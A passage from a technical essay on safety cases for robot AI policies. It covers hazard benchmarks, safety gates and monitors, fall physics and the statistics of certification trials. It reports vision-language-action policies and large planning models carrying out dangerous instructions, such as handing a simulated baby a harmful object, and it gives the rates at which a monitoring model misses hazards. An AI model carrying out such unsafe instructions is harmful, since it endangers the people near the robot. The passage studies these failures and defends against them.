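| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 68% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 66% | 61% |

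The policies did the dangerous tasks almost as often as the safe ones. π0 handed a simulated baby a dangerous object in 67% of attempts and a harmless one in 71%. Commit rates matter too, because success rates alone can rank the models wrongly. In the socket task, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed to the dangerous action far more often (62% against 46%), so it was worse at avoiding that action.

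Chen and colleagues also compared early and late versions of each model and found that success on the unsafe tasks rose along with success on the safe ones, which they call hazard amplification. The name is a little dramatic, since a policy trained only on completed tasks has no examples of refusal to imitate. But the result shows that the general knowledge of knives and babies that a VLA inherits from its language model is not enough on its own to keep the arm from unsafe tasks, though some developers may have hoped it would be.

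One task looks like an exception. When the object to be microwaved was an egg, π0's commit rate fell from 35% to 11% and NORA's from 48% to 8%. The policies may have detected the danger, or an egg may be harder to handle than the object in the safe scene, because the twins match the type of movement but cannot match everything about the objects.

The same pattern appeared in tests on a real Franka Panda arm, which used a soft mannequin in place of the baby, a disconnected power strip and an unlit cigarette. Across five families of tasks, with 100 trials per instruction, π0 succeeded in 46.0% of safe trials and 39.6% of unsafe ones.

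Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first added generated demonstrations in which the arm starts a dangerous task and then returns to its resting position. In simulation, π0's success on unsafe tasks fell from 33% to 4% and its commit rate from 61% to 6%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. On the real arm, success on unsafe tasks fell to 0.4%. These effects are large, but the refusal demonstrations used the same kind of paired scenes as the tests, and Chen and colleagues report no test on hazards left out of the refusal training. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in pairs whose two scenes look very similar, such as the two handovers to the baby, which suggests that the policy had partly learned what dangerous scenes look like rather than what makes them dangerous.

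The other remedy was a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which checked the instruction and a camera image about every 20 steps and could hold the arm still. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 73% of the chemical ones, but none of the property ones, because it treated throwing valuables away as nearly harmless. It also stopped a third of the safe scenes in the fire category, which would disrupt routine work such as moving solvent.

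### Larger models do better

The VLAs in HazardArena are small by current standards. Developers now also let the largest general-purpose models plan a robot's movements directly, and *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real arm. It counted actions as harmful if they could have caused harm, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. The models ran first without protection and then with a written safety policy and three gates. At each gate, a fast decision model uses the current camera images to score one thing: the instruction, the proposed action, or the moment before the robot opens its gripper or pours. A low score blocks the step.

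| Model | Simulation: harm unprotected | Simulation: harm with policy and gates | Real arm: unprotected | Real arm: with policy and gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
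| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

(The totals include a few tasks about deliberate attacks, which caused almost none of the harm except with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7.)

The best of these models recognise many dangers that the small VLAs ignored. Without the written policy, however, they did poorly when the instruction was harmless but the obvious way to carry it out was dangerous. For example, when told to put a cup of milk in a basket, GPT-6 Astra carried it straight over a power strip. The gates' own contribution is uncertain because the planning model received the written policy at the same time, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the two separately.

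Four models caused no harm on the real arm, but each completed only 11 of the 13 tasks safely. None of them completed the other two, which were to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand somebody a small knife. The arm typically declined or took the knife somewhere else. This behavior is acceptable in a safety case, provided that nobody counts it as evidence that the robot can hand over knives.

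### What a benchmark score adds to a safety case

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark mostly tests understanding, not movement. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe version 2.0, which has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on American hospital records. The model says which injury is likely, how severe it would be and whether a given action would help. Three leading models averaged 92.3% at naming the injury.
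- 287 generated videos of accidents about to happen or not. The model names the last moment at which a robot could have intervened. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.
- 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load. The model points to the objects it may handle. Models broke the rule in between 38.6% and 75% of cases.

Those scores are from September 2025 and are well out of date. On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a task and passes the movements to a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains on two related tests, one of obeying physical safety constraints and one of noticing people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives the figures from the company's chart.

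| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which is closer to what a robot's planner does at work. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planner will refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. The announcement defers the scores to a separate technical report.

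To see what such a score is worth in a safety case, write the rate of serious injury from one semantic hazard as

f × p × s

where f is how often per hour the dangerous situation arises, p is the probability that the robot then does the dangerous thing, and s is the share of those acts that seriously injure someone. Suppose staff ask the warehouse robot to leave solvent by the heater once in 1,000 hours, the robot complies one time in ten, and one such placement in a hundred ends in a serious burn. That makes one serious injury per million hours, which uses up the robot's whole limit on a single hazard.

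A benchmark estimates p for its own scenes, but usually not s. It doesn't estimate f because its designers chose the scenes for their danger, so the developer has to estimate f from the site. The developer can also reduce f directly, for instance by keeping the solvent in a locked cabinet that the robot cannot open. This usually makes a better argument in the safety case because it doesn't depend on the model, and it is also consistent with the order of preference in ISO 12100.

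Low scores are more useful than high ones. A model that breaks 40% of the rules about its own body is not fit to enforce them, but a high score supports only a narrow claim about a particular model on particular scenes. *ARC* (2026) makes this objection to ASIMOV-Agentic, calling it necessary but insufficient because it does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A developer can also run the same benchmark before and after retraining, and use a drop in one category to decide which claims to examine first. The scenes themselves are a good source of hazards that a team might not have thought of.

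Timing is another omission. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks of timely intervention use simulations or videos and do not measure the whole delay on a real robot. This could be serious for Gemini Robotics ER 2 because, as Utomo points out, its streaming service accepts one image per second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m between images and could be touching the robot before the model receives an image of them within 1 m. Even without the delay, a 7% error rate is hundreds of times the one-in-10,000 miss rate that already looked too high for a person detector in the safety layer.

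In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind reports gains in safety but tells users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. A developer who cites the card's scores in a safety case for a robot among people would have to explain why that warning does not apply.

### Arguing that a robot handles instructions safely

The warehouse robot's stage C case still needs an argument that no instruction leads to a dangerous act. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose RAISE, a way to argue such a claim for cars that take spoken or written instructions.

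RAISE starts from hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a routine procedure in the car industry. Engineers list what the vehicle should do, ask how each function could fail, and combine the failures with driving situations. They rate each combination by its severity, its likelihood and how well people could control it, then set a safety goal for the worst ones. Yu and colleagues use nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing, and ask what a dangerous instruction would do in each. They extend HARA by adding "safe events", which describe what should happen in the same situations when the car obeys a safe instruction.

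The results go into two GSN templates with blanks for the details of the system. The Reject Instruction pattern sets out the argument that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, broken down by situation. The Accept Adequate Instructions pattern does the same for the claim that it obeys suitable ones. Both are necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but could not be driven. An algorithm then fills in the templates, refines the argument and searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims.

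Yu and colleagues applied this to SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the driving simulator CARLA. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in CARLA when other road users behave randomly. The claims below it are that SimLingo processes its camera images properly, reaches its destination, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. CARLA's public leaderboard scores driving models on set routes in varied traffic and weather. A good score is fair evidence that a model reaches its destination in the simulator, but little evidence of what it does when a passenger tells it to reverse towards a pedestrian. In their case study, Yu and colleagues give no rate at which SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones in any of the nine situations. The leaves about instructions are therefore best read as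 a list of tests to run, and Yu and colleagues suggest using them to find outstanding safety requirements. Twin scenes in the style of HazardArena would suit this purpose, because "reverse" with a clear road tests one pattern and "reverse" with a pedestrian behind the car tests the other.

Even if every leaf of the safety argument had full evidence, inferring "rejects dangerous instructions" from the nine situations assumes that the list is complete and that the situations do not occur together. They can, for example when a car reverses at an intersection. Yu and colleagues also conclude that people must explicitly label instructions as safe or dangerous in their context. Nobody can finish that labelling for free-form speech.

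Both patterns would carry over to a warehouse robot, but most of their content would not. The danger in a driving instruction comes mainly from the manoeuvre and the traffic, whereas in a warehouse it comes mainly from the objects. The developer would therefore have to replace the nine situations with classes such as "flammable goods near heat" and show that the robot can tell which objects belong to them.

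The robot's safety case would also need claims that neither pattern contains. For example, the robot was right to accept the instruction in the task with the milk and the power strip, but it created a danger in carrying it out. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just after the robot has picked up a dumbbell to put there, so an instruction that was safe when accepted becomes dangerous halfway through. In a third, the robot moves a hot pan and is later asked to put it in somebody's hands, and whether that is safe depends on what the robot remembers.

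Refusing an instruction can cause harm. If a worker's sleeve is caught in the gripper and the worker shouts "back up", a robot that treats reversing near people as dangerous will refuse and make matters worse. RAISE gives its safe events no risk rating, and the SimLingo study gives avoiding penalty points in the simulator as its reason for accepting safe instructions. For a robot that touches things, engineers should rate the failure to obey a safe instruction as they would any other failure.

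### When cutting the power is dangerous

All the remedies so far end in the robot holding still or declining to act. A humanoid cannot hold still with its power off, so it needs another safe state, meaning the condition a robot goes to when it must stop its task, chosen so that it harms no one. (ISO has a separate project for such robots, ISO 25785-1.)

A crude model shows the size of the problem. Treat the robot as a uniform rod of height L = 1.7 m and mass 65 kg that pivots at its feet. By conservation of energy, the top reaches the floor at

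v = √(3gL) ≈ 7 m/s

which is seven times the speed at which the wheeled robot in the earlier examples travels. If the rod starts from rest at a lean of 5°, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time, so to stay clear of the fall they must be about 3.7 m away when the power goes off. The wheeled robot at 1 m/s needed 1.4 m. A real humanoid has knees and may crumple inside a smaller circle, but it may also be walking, or holding something out in front of it.

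The simplest alternative is for the robot to crouch or sit down under power, as Digit 5 can. But crouching requires the motors, the battery and the balance controller, and the robot may be stopping because one of these has failed. The safety case therefore needs one argument for stops when everything works and another for stops when something has broken. Designers also need to decide what the emergency stop button does, because staff who have worked with industrial arms will expect it to cut the power at once.

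Designers can try to make the robot collapse gently when it fails. Electric motors resist being turned when a circuit joins their windings together, even with no battery, so the legs can fold slowly instead of going limp. The robot may also be able to control which way it falls. But with its centre of mass at 0.85 m, the robot in the example still releases about 540 joules in falling to the floor. The 4 kg effective mass in the earlier force calculation carried less than half a joule at its permitted speed. Only part of the 540 joules would reach a person underneath, but a small part would be enough to injure them.

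A wheeled base avoids most of this, provided that it stands up without active balancing. It can still tip if it brakes harder than

a = g × b / h

where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front edge of its wheels and h is the height of its centre of mass. With b = 0.25 m and h = 0.8 m, the limit is 3.1 m/s², and the robot in the earlier examples, which brakes at 2.5 m/s², stays upright. If it lifts a heavy box until h is 1.0 m, the limit falls to 2.45 m/s² and the protective stop starts to tip it over. The price of wheels is that the robot cannot climb stairs, which in a warehouse may not matter.

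Finally, the operator can keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. This is the easiest argument to make and suits an early stage, but it gives up the main commercial attraction of a humanoid, its ability to work where people do.

| Safe state | New evidence |
|---|---|
| Crouch under power | Crouches from every posture, in mid-step, with the heaviest load, on the worst floor and after a push; time taken; failure rate of everything the crouch depends on |
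| Controlled collapse | Impact forces on a test dummy, with each joint failing in turn; where the load lands |
| Wheeled base | Tipping tests with the heaviest load at full height and reach, on the steepest ramp, under the hardest braking |
| Separation | Measured fall zone, including shelves the robot could bring down; proof that people stay out, or that sensors detect them in time |

A learned policy makes each of these harder, because it can cause the fall. A robot that pulls hard on a jammed drawer, or lifts a box at arm's length, may fall without exceeding any limit on speed or contact force. For a balancing robot, the safety layer's failure rate λ is therefore independent of the policy only if the layer also limits how far the policy can upset the robot's balance, given the actual weight it is carrying. Otherwise the developer must remeasure the fall rate for each new version of the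 policy.

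## How much testing does an expansion need?

When a developer has to remeasure a failure rate, the number of trials needed depends on how small a failure probability the trials must rule out. For the worst harms, that probability is so small that no affordable number of trials is enough.

### What a clean run of trials rules out

Suppose that a robot fails each trial with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that N trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)^N. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

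(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 95% means that if the robot's true failure probability were above the bound, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that the robot meets the bound.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at five minutes a trial |
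|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

If events occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning gives T ≈ 3/λ. The hypothetical limit for the warehouse robot was one serious injury per million hours, so showing by testing alone that the robot meets it would take about 3 million hours without a serious injury. That is about 342 years for one robot running day and night, or almost three and a half years for a hundred.

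A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than the average American driver. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) quote this figure in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*.

The formula assumes independent trials that resemble the robot's real work. Grasping one bottle from one spot 59 times is closer to repeating a single trial than to running 59 independent ones. Engineers should pick each trial's conditions at random from those in the stage, in the proportions the robot will encounter.

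### When some trials fail

If the robot fails k of its N trials, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the bound. It finds the p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of N. When k = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a clean run. The table shows how many trials it takes to rule out a failure probability of 1 in 20. The 90% column comes from *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing policies whose inner workings the tester cannot see.

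| Failures observed | Trials needed, 90% confidence | Trials needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |
| 5 | 184 | 208 |

Allowing some failures makes the test longer, but a good robot is more likely to pass it. A robot that fails one trial in 100 has a fifth of the target failure rate, yet it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. With 124 trials and up to two failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to 87%.

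The developer has to choose the test plan before the trials begin. GS and colleagues suggest adding trials only while certification still looks feasible, to save effort, but the Clopper-Pearson bound isn't valid for this without a correction. Suppose a developer runs 59 trials, continues to 93 if there was a failure, and then to 124 if there was another. If the robot fails 1 trial in 20, each check alone would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time, but the three checks together would pass it about 9% of the time.

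### Failing at the task and causing harm

Leaving a parcel on the shelf and crushing a hand are both failures, but they need separate counts and very different limits. A bound of 1 in 20 on the failure rate may be good enough for parcels left on the shelf.

A developer can rarely run enough trials to show directly that a robot meets its injury limit, but trials can bound one factor in the injury rate. In the example of the solvent and the heater, the rate of serious injury was f × p × s, where f is how often staff gave the dangerous instruction (once in 1,000 hours), p is the chance that the robot followed it, and s is the chance that the placement ended in a serious burn (1 in 100). To keep this hazard to a tenth of the robot's total limit, p must not exceed 1 in 100, which takes 299 trials of that instruction without a dangerous placement. Showing the same thing from burns alone would take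 30 million hours of operation without a serious burn. The shorter test depends on f and s being right, and the trials provide no evidence about either.

Counting only harm can make a clumsy policy look careful. HazardArena's twin scenes address this problem. GS and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run while staying within a safety limit. Under normal conditions, one policy broke the limit in 97.5% of episodes. When they added noise to its sensor readings, it broke the limit in none of 10,000 episodes, but its task failure rate rose from 16% to 86%.

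Their remedy is to count an episode as a failure if the robot either does not achieve the task or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. This combined failure rate is never lower than either separate rate, so an upper bound on it applies to both. But their experiments allow a failure rate of 1 in 20, which is far too lenient for injuries. A safety case could use the combined rate to identify robots that look safe only because they fail at the task, and still set a stricter limit for harm.

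The bound also depends heavily on the budget. The policies trained under a safety constraint had a cost limit of 25 per episode, whereas the main tests allow 100. Under small disturbances, the average bound for the best running policy is 3% with a budget of 100 and 80% with a budget of 25. A reviewer should therefore ask who set the budget and when.

### The price of many conditions

In the earlier example of a domain with six attributes, permitting glass created 20 new pairs of conditions, such as glass in dim light. Suppose the developer runs 59 trials on each pair and permits the pairs with no failures. If the robot's true failure rate is 1 in 20 for every pair, each pair has a 4.9% chance of passing by luck, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

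The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 20 conditions, so each gets 0.25%. Solving 0.95^N = 0.0025 gives 117 clean trials per condition, or 2,340 in all.

| Conditions certified jointly at 1 in 20 | Clean trials each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs that include glass | 117 | 2,340 |
| 160 triples that include glass | 158 | 25,280 |
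| All 1,024 combinations with glass | 194 | 198,656 |

The number of conditions grows faster than the number of trials per condition. At five minutes a trial, the trials in the last row would take one robot almost two years.

Careful scheduling can reduce the totals in the first two rows, because each trial, such as one with a heavy glass jar in dim light, counts towards five of the 20 pairs. So 468 well-chosen trials could supply 117 for every pair. The correction is also unnecessary if the developer commits in advance to permitting all 20 pairs or none. For a bad pair to be permitted, the robot would then have to complete that pair's own 59 trials without a failure, which happens less than 5% of the time. But a robot that fails 1 time in 100 would almost never be approved under that plan, because it would have to complete all 1,180 trials without a failure.

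### Mapping a domain in simulation

CORE-RL applies this kind of correction to map where a policy works. The method suits an operator who buys a policy as a sealed program or an online service, because the tester only has to send observations and receive actions. GS and colleagues disturb the observations, the actions or both, and run 10,000 episodes at each point on a grid of disturbance levels. A point belongs to the policy's operating domain if the upper bound on unified failure is at most 5%, with 90% confidence across the whole grid.

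The study tested four training methods on three simulated robots: the four-legged runner, a car, and a simple point that moves to a goal. With no disturbance, 10 of the 12 policies failed. The two that passed, one for the runner and one for the point, came from the same method, which penalises unsafe behaviour during training. The table shows the upper bounds for the runner when a bounded disturbance affects every step.

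| Disturbance to actions | No sensor disturbance | Sensor disturbance 0.03 | Sensor disturbance 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.03 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.06 | 3.9% | 5.1% | 6.9% |

Seven of the nine points pass. The policy tolerates an action disturbance of 0.06 and a sensor disturbance of 0.03 separately, but not together. Testing one disturbance at a time would miss this interaction. The type of noise also matters. When GS and colleagues used Gaussian noise at levels of 0.05 and 0.10, the same policy passed only at the point with no noise. The method certifies only the points on the grid, so calling the whole area a domain assumes that the policy would also pass between them.

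Results near the threshold are easy to misread. For the car policy trained by the most successful method, delaying actions seems to have made little difference, and the policy seems close to the pass mark in every setting. All 12 measured failure rates are between 4.0% and 4.9%. The policy narrowly failed the undisturbed test, with a bound of 5.1%. GS and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable when its actions are delayed, but in their results it passes in seven of the nine settings with a delay and in none of the three without one.

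All of this was done in simulation, with small networks very unlike a VLA. GS and colleagues say that the method still needs a test in a real deployment. A nine-point grid takes 90,000 episodes, or 7,500 hours on a real robot at five minutes each. Running that many episodes is practical only in a simulator, so the resulting bounds apply only to behavior in the simulator.

### Replacing some real trials with simulated ones

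Studies of robot manipulation typically report only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, uses a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Engineers draw many scenes at random from the conditions of interest and simulate all of them. They then pick some of the scenes at random, set them up physically and run the robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

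average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

with the second average taken over the scenes that have both scores. Suppose the policy succeeds in 82% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 60 scenes that engineers also set up physically, it succeeds in 80% in simulation and 70% in reality. The simulator is 10 points too optimistic, so the estimate is 72%. A confidence interval then accounts for the limited number of both kinds of trial.

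The simulator needs to predict which scenes will go wrong, but it need not be right on average, because the correction removes a constant bias. If it predicts them well, the differences between real and simulated scores vary little, and a few pairs are enough to measure them. If simulated successes are unrelated to real ones, the differences vary more than the real scores alone, and the simulations can widen the interval. Badithela and colleagues give an example in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

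In tests with a physics simulator and two policies, one a version of the VLA π0, the method reached similar bounds with 20 to 25% fewer real trials. This saving is useful but modest, and it applies to average performance. The method helps much less with rare harm. If 60 paired trials produce no injury in simulation or reality, they still cannot rule out that in up to 1 scene in 20 the robot causes an injury the simulator misses. Running another million simulations would not change that figure.

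### Comparing two versions of a policy

After retraining, a developer may mainly want to know whether version 2 is better or worse than version 1. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer a test called N-SCORE that allows the developer to look at the results after every trial and stop as soon as they are clear. It works like a gambler's account that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each version, the account changes by the rule

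new balance = old balance × (1 + ξ × (score of version 2 − score of version 1))

Scores and the stake ξ both range from 0 to 1, and the method sets the stake from earlier results before each pair. If version 2 is no better than version 1, the balance does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop when the balance reaches 20 and declare version 2 better with 95% confidence, however often they have checked the results. With a constant stake of 0.5, each pair in which only version 2 succeeds multiplies the balance by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough to reach 20.

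Scores can also give partial credit. If both versions fail but one completes 90% of the task while the other never moves, a count of successes treats them as equal, whereas N-SCORE can use the difference. Snyder and colleagues tried the test on records of more than 4,500 real runs and 2,000 simulated ones. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential test that uses only success and failure. Detecting a small difference between versions still takes many trials.

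A safety case usually needs to show something slightly different, that version 2 is not worse. Failing to find that it is worse is not enough, because the developer may have stopped testing too soon. The developer can instead add a small margin, say 0.05, to every score of version 2 and test whether it then beats version 1. If it does, version 2 is at most 0.05 worse. The comparison should score harm separately, because partial credit for progress would reward a robot for getting further with a dangerous act.

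### Why old results do not simply add up

All these bounds hold for the conditions that the trials sampled. Write the overall failure probability as

p = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

where each t is the share of the robot's work done under one condition and each q is its failure probability there. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, use a sum of this form to compare two environments. An expansion changes the shares. Suppose the warehouse robot has had 2,995 clean trials with plastic objects, and one object in ten will now be glass. The old trials bound the failure probability for plastic at 1 in 1,000, but for glass it could be anything up to 1, so the overall bound is about 10%.

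Retraining can change every q at once. The new version has no trials of its own, so Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat newly trained parameters as candidates that need validation before release. Frequent retraining makes some claims impossible to establish by testing. A fleet of 1,000 robots working day and night accumulates about 2.2 million hours in 90 days, so if the developer replaces the policy every quarter, no version will complete the 3 million hours that the injury limit requires. Evidence that takes this long to collect has to be about parts that stay the same, such as the brakes and the safety layer.

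According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, because a small change can severely reduce a system's reliability but rarely does. That is a fair point about conventional software, but it is less reassuring for a learned policy, which may fail because a camera has moved. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), a work on engineering reliability in general, observes that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data.

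### Learning from safe operation

A Bayesian calculation can combine test results with other reasons for confidence, such as careful design. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may introduce hidden optimism. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only a few defensible beliefs and uses the most pessimistic result from all the priors that fit them.

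Bishop and colleagues apply this to operators who start small, observe no accidents and then continue on a larger scale. The assessor supplies a single number P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Suppose it has operated for some time without a mishap and the operator wants to run it for k times as long again. The chance of a mishap in that further period is at most the largest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

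(1 − P) × (x − x^(1 + k)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past operation without a mishap. The risk of a future mishap is highest for intermediate values of x, because a frequent fault would already have appeared and a very rare one will probably not appear later either. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the risk is highest when x is about 0.7, and the chance of a mishap is at most 6%. With P = 0.92, the maximum falls below 5%, so the operator can be 95% confident of no mishap for five times the period already completed. Bishop and colleagues call this the confidence horizon.

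The horizon is an amount of operation, so a fleet uses it up faster as it grows. If ten warehouse robots work for six months without a mishap, they complete five robot-years, which gives a horizon of 25 robot-years. Ten robots would use that up in two and a half years, and a hundred would use it up in three months. If a fleet starts from zero and adds robots at a constant rate, the horizon lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the fleet has already operated, or 1.45 times as long for k = 5.

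The result depends heavily on P. For 95% confidence over an equal further period, P has to be 0.82. Over a hundred times the period, it has to be about 0.95, so the operating record adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a mass-market self-driving car is free of faults. A developer could not defend a P of 0.92 for a VLA either. The argument can instead use a weaker belief, that the failure rate is probably very low, but this belief also needs support. In one of their examples, it reduces the distance required without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million, provided that the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target.

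*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests basing strong prior beliefs on safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful, because a monitor's effectiveness depends on the particular vehicle it monitors. Both can be right about robots, since confidence in a fixed speed limit can remain justified after retraining, but a monitor that has to recognise subtle dangers may have been effective only against the old version's mistakes.

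The calculation also assumes that people keep using the system in the same way. It can justify more hours or more robots in the same stage, but an expansion to glass or spoken instructions violates the assumption. Relying on a clean record alone is also ethically difficult, because the people near the first robots bear the risk while the record is being made. The safety case has to be acceptable before operation starts, and the record can then confirm it.

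### When the new conditions are no worse

Old evidence counts for more if there is good reason to think the change is harmless. Salako and colleagues ask the assessor for a probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one, then calculate how much clean operation the new situation still needs. Their method extends earlier work with Littlewood on replacing software with a version thought to be better.

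Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through an example in which a self-driving car has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. Before testing, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, since adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim is 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds progressively less, because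 the strength of the assessor's beliefs limits how high confidence can go.

In the calculations of Salako and colleagues, the amount of new testing required can start to rise again when there is a very large amount of old evidence. As clean operation accumulates in the old situation, the most pessimistic assumption becomes that the old situation was almost perfect and that the new one is therefore worse. This follows from the pessimism of the method, and an assessor can avoid it by justifying a stronger belief about how the two situations are related.

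For a robot's expansion, the obstacle is usually justifying the belief that the new stage is no harder than the last. Summer may well be easier than winter, but a stage that adds glass, strangers or free-form speech is nearly always harder than the one before it. An operator could argue that a second warehouse with better lighting and fewer people is no harder than the first, provided that the policy stays the same.

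A developer can also make the belief true by testing under harsher conditions than the robot will meet in service. If difficult conditions make up a larger share of the tests than of the real work, and each q is the same in both, the failure probability in service is no higher than in the tests. But the developer has to know which conditions are difficult. GS and colleagues rearranged the surroundings of their simulated car in a "mild" way and a "hard" way. In the tests without added noise, all four policies failed more often in the mild version. The policy that came closest to passing failed in 18.9% of mild tests and 15.8% of hard ones.

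### Limiting exposure to the new conditions

An operator can accept a weak bound for new conditions if the robot seldom meets them. Suppose trials have bounded the failure probability at 1 in 10,000 in the old conditions and, after 59 clean trials, at 1 in 20 in the new ones. If the new conditions make up 1% of the robot's work, the overall bound is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the two hold together with at least 90%.) The new conditions contribute five-sixths of the total despite their small share of the work. If the operator fixes that contribution at 5 in 10,000, the permitted share can rise as clean trials accumulate.

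| Clean trials in the new conditions | Bound there | Permitted share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 in 20 | 1% |
| 598 | 1 in 200 | 10% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 5,990 | 1 in 2,000 | 100% |

Tasks in service can count towards the next row if the robot's policy stays the same and somebody would notice a failure. Since the developer checks the results at each row, each check needs a stricter confidence level than a single test would. The share also has to be enforced as a limit. If glass rises from 1% to 3% of tasks while the bound is still 1 in 20, the overall figure rises from 6 to 16 in 10,000. In the warehouse, the software that assigns tasks could send any glass beyond the limit to a person.

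But an average over all the robot's work hides the risk to the people who meet the new conditions. Suppose the robot handles glass only at night, when one cleaner is nearby. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 tasks for day staff but 1 in 20 for the cleaner. If the robot does 20 glass-handling tasks a night, the evidence is compatible with an average of one failure a night. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody has shown that it is.

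The operator should therefore set a limit for the most exposed person as well as for the average. Meeting it may take more trials before anyone is exposed, or extra protection in the new conditions, such as keeping everyone out of the aisle while the robot carries glass. A bound of 1 in 20 can be tolerable when a failure means a broken jar behind a barrier, but it is unacceptable when a failure could injure somebody, no matter how small a share of the work the new conditions make up.

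## How would an operator know the case no longer holds?

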